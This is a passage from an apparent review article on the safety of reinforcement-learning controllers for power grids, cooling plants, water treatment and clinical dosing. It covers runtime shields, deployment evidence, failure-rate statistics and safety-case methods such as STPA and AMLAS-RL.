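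Training with attacks also made the agent worse in calm conditions, where it survived 29 percentage points less of the month than the agent trained without attacks. A utility that trains an agent for rare emergencies should check that it still copes with normal conditions.

The 2020 adaptability track has the same ambiguity. Agents trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewable generation. Every test scenario with 17% or 22% was completed by at least one agent, and the seven that no agent completed had 27% or 32%. Only 32% is outside the training range, so some of these failures occurred within it.

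### How a runtime shield checks an action

A runtime shield on a grid works in a few steps:

1. The agent reads the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. A fast model of the grid simulates the action and predicts the loading of every line.
3. If every prediction is within the limit, the shield passes the action.
4. If not, the shield replaces the action with a safe alternative, or refuses it and falls back on a default such as doing nothing.

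If $\tilde a$ is the proposed action, $\hat\rho_\ell$ the predicted loading of line $\ell$, and $\rho_{\max}$ the limit, the grid receives

$$a=\begin{cases}\tilde a & \text{if }\max_\ell\hat\rho_\ell\le\rho_{\max}\\ \text{a replacement or default} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent running the invented town's grid proposes to disconnect the overloaded line A, and the limit is 1. The shield's model gives these loadings for that action and three others:

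| Action | Line A | Line B | Line C | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect line A | – | 1.37 | 1.03 | No |
| Do nothing | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.60 | No |
| Split a substation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Redispatch 30 MW | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.53 | Yes, at a cost |

The shield blocks the disconnection. If it can search for alternatives, it finds the split. If it can only default to doing nothing, line A stays overloaded, and under RL2Grid's rules the simulator disconnects it after a few steps, or about a quarter of an hour. This leaves the town in the same state that the shield had blocked.

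The 30 MW redispatch passes the shield's check but violates the N-1 rule, as the earlier calculation showed, and the other passing action may violate it too. To enforce the rule, the shield would have to repeat its simulation for the loss of every component.

### The April 2026 shield study

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a shield with a two-level controller. A learned policy chooses either to do nothing or to disconnect a single line. A lower layer simulates that action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik describes the resulting safety as "independent of policy quality or training distribution".

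Malik trained the agents on a 14-substation grid, then tested them on that grid in normal conditions and after forcing a line out of service. A third test used a larger grid, without retraining the agents. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. A "plain" agent here is one without a hierarchy.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
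|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Plain agent | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal | Agent with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Normal | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Line outage | Plain agent | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Plain agent with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain agent | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
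| Larger grid | Hierarchy without shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage test gives the best evidence that a shield helps, because adding one to the plain agent tripled its survival. It also gives the best evidence against Malik's claim that safety is independent of the policy, because one shielded controller overloaded its lines and often failed while the other completed all 20 episodes. The better controller's shield stepped in only about once in four episodes, so its policy accounts for most of its success. Random actions behind a shield failed after about 102 steps even without an outage.

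On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the plain agent with no shield. The test was therefore too easy to show that the shield or the hierarchy makes a controller safer on an unfamiliar grid. On another unseen grid, which the paper does not name, the full system averaged 190.2 steps, but Malik reports no other controller's result for comparison.

Malik's study also lacks a more basic comparison, with a controller that does nothing. Zetto and colleagues' do-nothing controller lasted an average of 847 steps on a grid of the same size, over four times the length of Malik's episodes. When the only alternative is to disconnect a line, a policy that has learned to do almost nothing may look very safe. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

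The paper has other signs of haste. Malik describes the shield in one place as searching for the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, and in another as doing nothing. Malik also says the larger grid has 118 buses but gives it 59 lines and 37 loads, which match RL2Grid's 36-substation grid. A note to the author to replace the figures is still in the text. The results are worth repeating with longer episodes and a do-nothing baseline before anyone relies on them.

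### What the shield's guarantee depends on

A shield can keep a grid within its limits whatever the agent proposes, but only under certain conditions. Its model has to be accurate, for a start. If predicted loadings can be too low by a fraction $e$ of their value, the shield must use a limit of

$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+e}$$

to keep the true loading below 1. An error of 5% requires a limit of about 0.95, while Malik's 0.98 allows for about 2%. The experiment could hardly test this, because Grid2Op served as both the grid and the shield's model of it. Malik acknowledges that a real shield would need a fast, reliable approximation.

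A shield also needs accurate measurements. In Ohio in 2003, operators didn't know that a major line had gone out of service, and a shield with the same information would have simulated the grid as if that line were still working. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) found that grid agents coped fairly well with random disturbances but took harmful actions when their observations were carefully manipulated. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that even competition-winning agents were vulnerable to attack, and that training against an attacker made agents more robust. A shield that uses the same falsified data as the agent could approve a harmful action.

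How far ahead the shield checks also matters. Suppose the town has redispatched 30 MW, so line A is at 0.97, and imports grow by 1% per step. A one-step check gives 0.98, so the shield approves the action, but two steps later the line is overloaded. If the power station cannot increase its output and no switching action helps, the overload was already unavoidable when the shield approved the action.

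The number of possible action sequences grows quickly as a controller looks further ahead. With 203 actions, there are more than eight million sequences of three. Zetto and colleagues' agent uses tree search, which concentrates on the more promising sequences, and the standard version is limited to 250 simulations per decision. A version with no learned guidance for the search survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps, about as long as the guided versions and with less training. The researchers suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy. If so, the simulator's accuracy matters even more, because the controller uses the simulator to choose its actions as well as to check them.

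Finally, a shield can keep the grid safe only if a safe action exists. The policy's earlier choices influence whether one does, because they determine which states the grid reaches. A policy that keeps using up spare capacity can leave the shield with no safe action, even if the shield approved every step. Relays and other physical interlocks may still protect the equipment at that point, but customers can lose power.

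### Reward penalties and hard limits

Designers can instead discourage unsafe actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward when they cause harm. An agent that maximises expected reward will still take a risk if the gain exceeds the probability of harm times the penalty. If an action saves €1,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout, the penalty must exceed €1 billion to deter it. Even then, the agent has to estimate that probability correctly.

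Adding penalties to the reward does not reliably make an agent safer. The simple survival reward that worked best for Zetto and colleagues kept the grid running for 7,937 steps, compared with 4,484 for a reward that combined overloads, costs and distance from the original layout. They suggest that penalties for small overloads make the search discard sequences that would have saved the grid later. Van der Sar and colleagues found that the choice of reward made little difference for PPO. Survival ranged from 84% to 89% for agents trained and tested without attacks.

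Marchesini and colleagues tried constrained training, in which the penalty grows automatically while the agent exceeds its limit. On the 14-substation grid, the resulting agents performed poorly and often exceeded the limits. Their overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without constraints, perhaps because the task had become too hard to learn. Constrained training therefore cannot replace a shield.

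Hard limits can also remove useful options. Zetto and colleagues restricted an agent to the 82 switching actions that passed an N-1 test, and it did worse than with all 203. Some of the excluded layouts could relieve extreme congestion. van der Sar and colleagues limited an agent to nine actions chosen by experts. For agents trained with attacks, this raised survival under attack from 5.7% to 6.9% but lowered survival in calm conditions from 57.9% to 41.9%.

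### Forty thousand blackouts without a victim

Simulators let researchers study large numbers of failures. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran three controllers through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each. About 40,000 of the nearly 50,000 runs ended in failure, and the researchers sorted these failures into five types.

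The largest group made up 39% of failures, and in these the controllers had changed an average of 5.5 substations from their original layout. Most of this group must have come from the two controllers that switch substations, because the third did nothing and at least 82% of its failures were of other types. The two controllers may have switched the grid into a layout from which they could not recover. But they also switch more when the grid is already in trouble, so the unusual layout could be a symptom of that trouble.

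Lehna and colleagues also trained a model to warn of failures between 5 and 25 minutes ahead. It distinguished coming failures from survival with 87% accuracy, on data in which half the cases were failures. Real failures are much rarer. If one moment of grid stress in 1,000 came before a failure, and the model misclassified 13% of both failures and non-failures, only about one warning in 150 would be correct, and operators would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

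### What the simulator leaves out

Researchers can simulate thousands of storms, but only with the kinds of failure programmed into the simulator. In the competitions, Grid2Op controls the voltage and balances generation with demand, so agents don't have to. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without learning anything about preventing a blackout like Spain's. Excess voltage caused that blackout in less than a tenth of the time covered by one Grid2Op step.

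Marchesini and colleagues list other gaps. Real operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar. The benchmark uses realistic but synthetic generation and demand data, and it tests resilience with random attacks instead of a full N-1 check.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) is about a different kind of agent, but its four sources of mismatch apply here too:

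- **Observations:** a sensor fails or reports late.
- **Actions:** a circuit breaker sticks.
- **Dynamics:** generators respond to a fault differently from the model.
- **Reward:** the score ignores something that matters, such as wear on switches. Engineers still disagree about how often they can safely operate the same switch.

Measurements of how simulator-trained agents perform on real systems are easier to find outside power grids. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested agents on a small physical platform of connected devices. An agent trained on the real system reached a normalised score of about 0.49, so the task was possible, but the agent trained in simulation did not transfer effectively. A transmission grid has much better physical models than most such systems, so the gap there could be smaller, but discovering it by accident would be far more damaging.

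All the grid studies above tested agents only in simulation. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, warns that strong results do not guarantee safe operation of a real power system. Its developers still hope to obtain grid models and operating data from the industry to study how well agents transfer to real grids. Until someone measures that transfer, simulator results are more useful for ruling agents out than for approving them, since an agent that blacks out a simplified grid has little chance on a real one.

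## Learning controllers in working plants

A few companies have connected learning agents to real equipment, mainly cooling systems, a distillation column and water filters. They report useful savings and describe careful safeguards, but their runs are too short to show that serious failures are rare.

Only some of these uses are in critical infrastructure. The EU directive mentioned at the beginning also covers drinking water, waste water and digital infrastructure, which includes data centres, but it doesn't cover shopping centres or chemical plants. Also, not every AI system in a utility is a learning agent. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, tasks in which software doesn't operate the equipment.

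| Site | What the agent set | Documented run | Reported gain | Fallback | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling | Nine months to mid-2018 | 12%, rising to about 30% | Operators and the old rules | Apparently still running in 2026 |
| Two commercial buildings | Chillers, pumps and cooling towers | Three months each, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | The building's own controller | No broad rollout by 2026 |
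| Japanese chemical plant | Valves on a distillation column | 35 days, then about a year of testing | Less steam | Manual control, the earlier method | Adopted in 2023 |
| Drayton Valley, Canada | Chemical dose and filter washing | In use by 2025 | 13% less chemical | Operators | Now a commercial product |
| Jiangsu grid, China | Generator voltages | Six weeks of live data | 3.6% lower line losses, in simulation | Not needed in simulation | Real control pilot under way in 2020 |

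### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google introduced software that recommended data centre cooling settings for staff to apply by hand. Staff found this too much work, so the company connected the software directly to the controls. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the most efficient settings that meet the safety constraints.

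Each unit of cooling took 12% less energy at launch than before, and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. Because they compare the system with past performance, changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain.

Researchers disagree about whether this is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as such without a public primary source showing that it is more than predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), by staff of Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane, calls its own system reinforcement learning and describes the core algorithm as similar to Google's. The safety problem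 is much the same under either label, since both systems choose actions using a model learned from data.

It is also unclear whether the system is still running. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as if it were, but repeats savings figures from 2016.

### Two buildings on alternate days

Luo, Paduraru and their co-authors provide better evidence of savings. Their agent, BCOOLER, controlled two chilled-water plants, one for a university campus and one for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

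At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings in an ordinary building might be larger.

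BCOOLER starts each decision with about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, all within fixed limits on its commands. Several neural networks then predict what each would do to energy use and to measurements such as water temperature. BCOOLER keeps a candidate only if

$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le u$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of their predictions, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution, and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8.0°C. If the average prediction is 7.8°C, the spread is 0.15°C and $\alpha$ is 2, the cautious prediction is 8.1°C and BCOOLER discards the candidate. Among the remaining candidates, it sometimes explores by favouring those whose energy use is uncertain, in case they use less than predicted.

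This filter works only if the predictions are good, and several things made them worse. The old controller had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict that data well without using the settings at all. That made them useless for choosing between settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions moved as engineers expected. Sensor readings also drifted as the sensors lost calibration, then jumped when someone recalibrated them.

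Writing down the limits was also difficult, because building managers had never needed to state them so precisely. The final list had 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action. BCOOLER sometimes broke the limits on measurements, about as often as the old controller did, partly because some limits were too tight. These breaches were tolerable in a cooling system, but a similar rate would be alarming for a limit that prevents an explosion.

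### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, an agent from the automation company Yokogawa ran one at JSR's chemical plant for 840 hours, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Yokogawa (2022) reports that existing automatic controllers couldn't handle the task, so staff had been adjusting the valves by hand.

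PROCESS Worldwide reports that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, officially adopted the agent after about a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) measures the reduction in steam against the amount previously needed to maintain the liquid level, a narrower baseline than the plant's total energy use.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cites real uses of learning agents on another industrial distillation column and on a photobioreactor, a vessel for growing organisms that need light.

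### Drinking water in Drayton Valley

The clearest case of a learning agent in critical infrastructure is at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people. The agent, from RL Core, adjusts the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump so filters can catch them. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that the agent also decides how often to wash the filters. Operators set the permitted ranges, and the software runs on servers at the plant.

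Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* credits the project with cutting chemical use by 13% and the water wasted washing filters by 15%. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports a 13% cut in chemical costs and says that the plant's response time fell from 12 hours to one. Neither account explains how it allowed for variation in the incoming water, which can change the dose a plant needs.

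RL Core has since turned the technology into a product that keeps learning after installation. Ganesh Rao, the company's chief executive, says in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* that operators can always take over, because the company believes it is too early for AI to run a plant by itself. Rao gives the example of a televised football game. Operators know it will change demand, but the agent lacks that information.

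Research at Drayton Valley has been more cautious than the marketing. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents there predicted sensor readings but didn't control anything. Martha White, one of the authors, co-founded RL Core. The plant has no simulator, so the team built models from stored data to help choose the agents' training settings. The models that looked up similar past moments gave fairly realistic forecasts for one sensor over 30,000 steps. The two neural networks did worse, and for some sensors their forecasts tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. An engineer who tested a controller on such a network could approve it based on forecasts that don't match how the real plant behaves.

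### Voltage control in Jiangsu

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent installed in the control centre of the Jiangsu grid company in November 2019. Every five minutes it received live data on the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang and chose voltage settings for 12 generators. Over six weeks, the data included 1,019 cases in which the voltage was outside its limits. The agent's settings fixed 1,014 of them and improved the other five.

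For these results, the researchers used live data but calculated the effect of each setting with a power-flow program rather than applying it to a live grid. The agent gave valid settings in 99.41% of 7,249 cases and failed to do so in about 43, or roughly one a day. The test also overstated the agent's performance, because the researchers made extra copies of the data and shuffled everything before setting aside 20% for testing. With three copies of each case, about 96% of test cases would also have been in the training data.

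The benefit may not require reinforcement learning. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) used random search to find successful generator voltage settings, then trained a neural network to copy them. The network failed on 2.1% of 1,000 test cases from Jiangsu, compared with 2.2% for a reinforcement learning agent that also gave a single fixed answer. Random search, with up to 1,000 attempts per case, still failed on 1.3%, which suggests that adjusting generator voltages alone cannot fix every problem.

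In 2020, Diao and colleagues said that a pilot of real closed-loop control was under way in a small zone, where the agent would switch equipment that raises or lowers the voltage. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes similar software in a provincial control centre, with a power-flow check before anyone carries out an action. But in 2024 Di Shi, who co-wrote the 2020 Jiangsu paper, still described real-world use as "underexplored" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written with staff of the New England grid operator.

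Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* reports demonstrations of AI voltage control at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, though the software may not use reinforcement learning. The team first tested the software with real equipment in a laboratory because, as one of its engineers told Sandia Lab News, simulations don't really capture communication problems.

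### Layers between the agent and the equipment

Software shields like those in the grid simulations are only part of the protection in a working plant. A well-protected plant has several layers:

1. **Limits on commands.** The agent can choose only from ranges that operators have set.
2. **A local check.** The plant's own control system compares each command with its own constraints, and can reject or change it.
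3. **Automatic handover.** If the agent breaks a constraint, the plant returns to a neutral state or to its old controller.
4. **Independent shutdown.** Separate equipment stops the process if a measurement becomes dangerous, whatever the agent or the controller is doing.

Google's system has the first three, and operators can also switch off the agent at any time. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including one that makes handovers gradual so that settings don't jump. They also kept the agent within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. In the two commercial buildings, engineers modified the control system so that it could switch safely between BCOOLER and the old rules.

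Each of these layers can fail. Suppose a flow meter at a water plant sticks at twice the true flow. The agent doubles the chemical dose to match. The local check uses the same meter, so the dose looks correct, and the total is still within the operators' range because the plant sometimes treats that much water. Automatic handover doesn't help, because no one has detected a fault and the old controller would use the same reading. A separate sensor downstream, with its own switch to stop the pump, would catch the error.

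Independent shutdown equipment needs its own sensors, wiring, and valve or circuit breaker. It should also be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Even then, a shutdown makes a plant safe only if stopping is safe. Protective relays disconnect equipment on power grids when there is a fault, and in the 2003 blackout they saved the equipment but left millions of people without power.

Handing a plant back to its old controller also works only if there is enough time. A cooling system usually warms up slowly enough to allow this, provided that staff have maintained the old controller and still know how to run it. During the 24 seconds of the Spanish grid collapse, switching to another controller would probably have achieved nothing.

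### How much a failure-free run proves

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

| Record without failure | Hours | Rules out rates above about |
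|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa's 35-day run | 840 | One failure in 280 hours (12 days) |
| One plant for a year | 8,760 | One in 2,920 hours (four months) |
| One plant for 34 years | 300,000 | One in 100,000 hours (11 years) |

Even a fairly unreliable controller can run for a month without failing. If Yokogawa's agent failed once in 1,000 hours on average, it would still have a 43% chance of running 840 hours without a failure. A single failure would also make it much harder to show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, which would then take about 474,000 hours, or 54 years on one plant.

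In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot show that software meets the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. To show fewer than one failure per billion hours, a single system would have to run without failure for over 300,000 years. They also warned against assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

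Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers have no real prior knowledge of a system's failure rate and it runs for some time without failing, they can be only about 50% confident that it will run for the same time again. By that reasoning, the 35-day test justified about 50% confidence in another 35 days without failure.

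Layered protection helps because engineers can test a shutdown device as often as they like. If it works in all 1,100 tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in about 370 attempts. If the agent also gave no dangerous commands during its 840 hours, they can be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one in 280 hours. Together, these bounds imply that a dangerous command would get past the device less than once in about 100,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

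That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies and that the device fails independently of the agent. If one in ten of the agent's dangerous commands came from a faulty sensor that also disabled the device, the combined bound would be only one in about 2,700 hours, and most of the benefit of the tests would be lost.

### Adding up hours from many plants

A company with 34 plants could collect about 300,000 operating hours in a year. Pooling them is the most practical way to learn about rare failures, but treating the plants as one long trial depends on several assumptions.

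Pooling the plants' records works only if their failure rates are similar. Suppose 33 plants never fail and one fails on average once in 20,000 hours, five times the target rate of one in 100,000. There is about a 65% chance that none fails in the first year, so the pooled record would probably look excellent despite the one bad plant.

Failures must also be independent. A regional heatwave or a bad software update could affect every plant on the same day. If a dangerous heatwave comes once in ten years, there is a 90% chance that none of the 34 plants is exposed to one in a given year. A year of running all 34 plants counts as only one year of experience with that hazard.

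Finally, the operating hours must all come from the same system. The researchers retrained BCOOLER every day on all the data collected so far, so a month without incidents is evidence about a series of related policies. RL Core's product also adapts to each plant. These agents may improve with experience, but yesterday's record is weaker evidence about today's policy than it would be if the policy were fixed. Hours under a fixed shutdown device are easier to add up, since the device doesn't change when the agent does.

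### Easy settings and missing failures

Companies have mostly used these agents where mistakes develop slowly and staff can correct them, as in cooling. Alberta Municipalities describes the Drayton Valley project as a low-risk way to innovate, and the Jiangsu pilot covered only a small zone.

The same caution limited what each agent was allowed to do. BCOOLER did not choose the order in which chillers switch on and off, because the effects of that decision unfold over weeks. Its trials took place mostly outside the hottest and coldest parts of the year. It saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, when the equipment also has the least spare capacity.

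Starting with easy problems is sensible, but it limits what the results show. A good record in adjusting water temperature is weak evidence about how an agent would control a grid in an emergency. The distillation column is the closest of these cases to a hazardous process, and even there the agent did one well-defined job.

Most of the evidence also comes from companies that have an interest in success and little reason to announce that they switched off an agent after it performed badly. Google, DeepMind and Trane staff wrote the report on the buildings. Yokogawa announced its own results, and Koul (2022) took the headline *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* from one of the company's developers.

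Even the successes can be hard to establish precisely. RL Core advertises a 47% cut in the chemicals for a scrubber, which cleans waste gases, from its work with the Edmonton utility EPCOR. The website of Alberta Enterprise, an investor, reports a 25% cut in chemical costs at Edmonton's Gold Bar plant. The two figures may measure different things. RL Core also lists a 14.6% cut in filter washing under EPCOR, close to the 15% that Alberta Municipalities reports for Drayton Valley.

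Unpublished failures would bias estimates of safety as well as savings. Suppose 20 companies each run an agent for 840 hours, and each agent fails once in that time on average. About seven will have no failures by luck. If only those seven publish, readers will see nearly 5,900 hours without a failure and conclude that the failure rate is below one in about 2,000 hours, which is less than half the true rate.

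Some operators may not know how many failures they have had. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, or trace and explain its actions. Gamble and Gao describe eight safety mechanisms but don't say how often any of them was triggered. Those numbers would be more informative than the absence of accidents, because blocked commands and handovers happen more often than accidents do. If a local check rejected 40 dangerous commands in a year, the plant would have 40 cases to investigate before any accident occurred.

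## Hazard analysis and the written safety argument

Trials, simulations, operating records and experiments with doctors each cover only part of what could go wrong with a learning agent. A safety case combines their evidence in one argument, so a reviewer can see which parts the evidence supports. The practice grew out of disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Engineers now use it in rail, aviation, nuclear power and medicine (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

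### From a claim to its evidence

Hawkins builds a small safety case for a pump that delivers insulin:

1. **Claim.** The pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. **Operating conditions.** A design document identifies the pump, and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
3. **Hazards.** The pump could cause low blood sugar, high blood sugar or an infection.
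4. **Safety requirements.** Each hazard needs its own claim, which engineers divide until each piece is specific enough to check. To prevent low blood sugar, for instance, they might require that the pump never deliver more than a set dose per hour.
5. **Evidence.** Test results or other records support each piece.
6. **Doubts.** The developers look for reasons why any part of the argument could be wrong.

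In this example, the last step changed the argument. The list of hazards had left out allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused, so the team added them and arranged for users to report any new hazard. Another doubt, that users might modify the pump, required no change because tests had shown the pump was tamper-proof.

A doubt can show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it. If a sepsis adviser suggests a tenfold overdose, the claim that it never does so is false. If old records are confounded, they can't establish that the adviser is better than doctors, though it might be.

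### Four ways for an action to be unsafe

Engineers often look for hazards by asking how each component of a system could fail. This works badly for a neural network because it has no separate part for preventing overdoses. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses to avoid, such as a death, and works back to the control actions that could lead to them. Engineers then consider four ways each action could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to a dosing agent and a grid agent.

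| The action | Vasopressor dose | Switching a substation |
|---|---|---|
| Is missing when needed | Blood pressure is very low and the patient gets no drug | A line stays overloaded |
| Does harm in that situation | Blood pressure is already high | The new layout breaks the N-1 rule |
| Comes too early or too late | The drug starts after hours of low pressure | The line disconnects before the switch |
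| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The dose drops to zero in one step | The grid stays in an emergency layout for days |

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to learning agents. Since they couldn't read the agent's rule, they divided its task into phases, disturbed the conditions in each and watched for unsafe actions. They tested a simulated delivery drone flying past a tree. It succeeded in all 20 flights in still air, 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18.

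The researchers concluded that the drone was safe in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That is too generous. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, a hazard they had listed but set aside in their conclusion. They do acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases and anything the simulator leaves out.

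### AMLAS, and what changes for agents that learn from reward

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. A team using the method starts from safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are correct. The method is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as X-rays that specialists have marked.

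Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it for learning agents as AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which system requirements apply to the component | No change |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable properties, such as error rates | Set requirements for sequences of actions |
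| 3. Data | Collect separate data for training, internal tests and verification | Write separate plans for the same three purposes |
| 4. Learning | Build and test the model | Also record the reward and any separate safety cost |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its requirements | Add tests of dangerous situations, with measures other than the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log errors | Log the sequence of states that led to each error |

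A specialist can judge a single X-ray reading as right or wrong, but whether a dose is safe may depend on the previous dose. An agent also creates much of its own training data by acting, so designers must plan how it gains experience, including which simulator it uses, where each episode starts and when it ends. The four properties AMLAS requires of data still apply. The simulator must be relevant to the real system, accurate and complete, and training must balance common and rare situations.

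Under AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. In the example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to meet three requirements.

| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000) | Independent random tests (500) | Independent tests starting near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
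| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3. The earlier passes were also weaker than they look. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate of about 58%. The second requirement applies to every mission, but the teams measured an average of 15.9 steps, which is compatible with many missions exceeding 20.

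*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lighter method called SAFE-RL. Developers answer 17 questions under three goals (readiness for the real world, risk management and human control) and must support each answer with evidence. SAFE-RL is better suited to finding gaps in a design than AMLAS-RL, which sets out what a team should produce at each stage.

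Three experts tried the SAFE-RL questionnaire on drones and ground vehicles. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, one expert had no complete answer and assumed that the drones already had some way of detecting anomalies. The answer still received a tick. A questionnaire can expose a missing safeguard, but someone has to reject answers that merely assume the safeguard exists.

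### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

The fullest published example for a dosing agent concerns the AI Clinician. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), safety engineers who applied AMLAS to it found that no fixed rule prevented it from making obviously dangerous decisions. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues then used clinical opinion and the literature to define four hazards and an unsafe decision for each. They looked for those decisions at 984,269 points in the records of MIMIC-III patients.

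Blood pressure in the table is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the decision | Original agent, compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low blood pressure | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) | Less often |
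| B. Excessive blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) | Less often |
| C. Too little fluid in the circulation | No fluid, with pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) | No significant difference |
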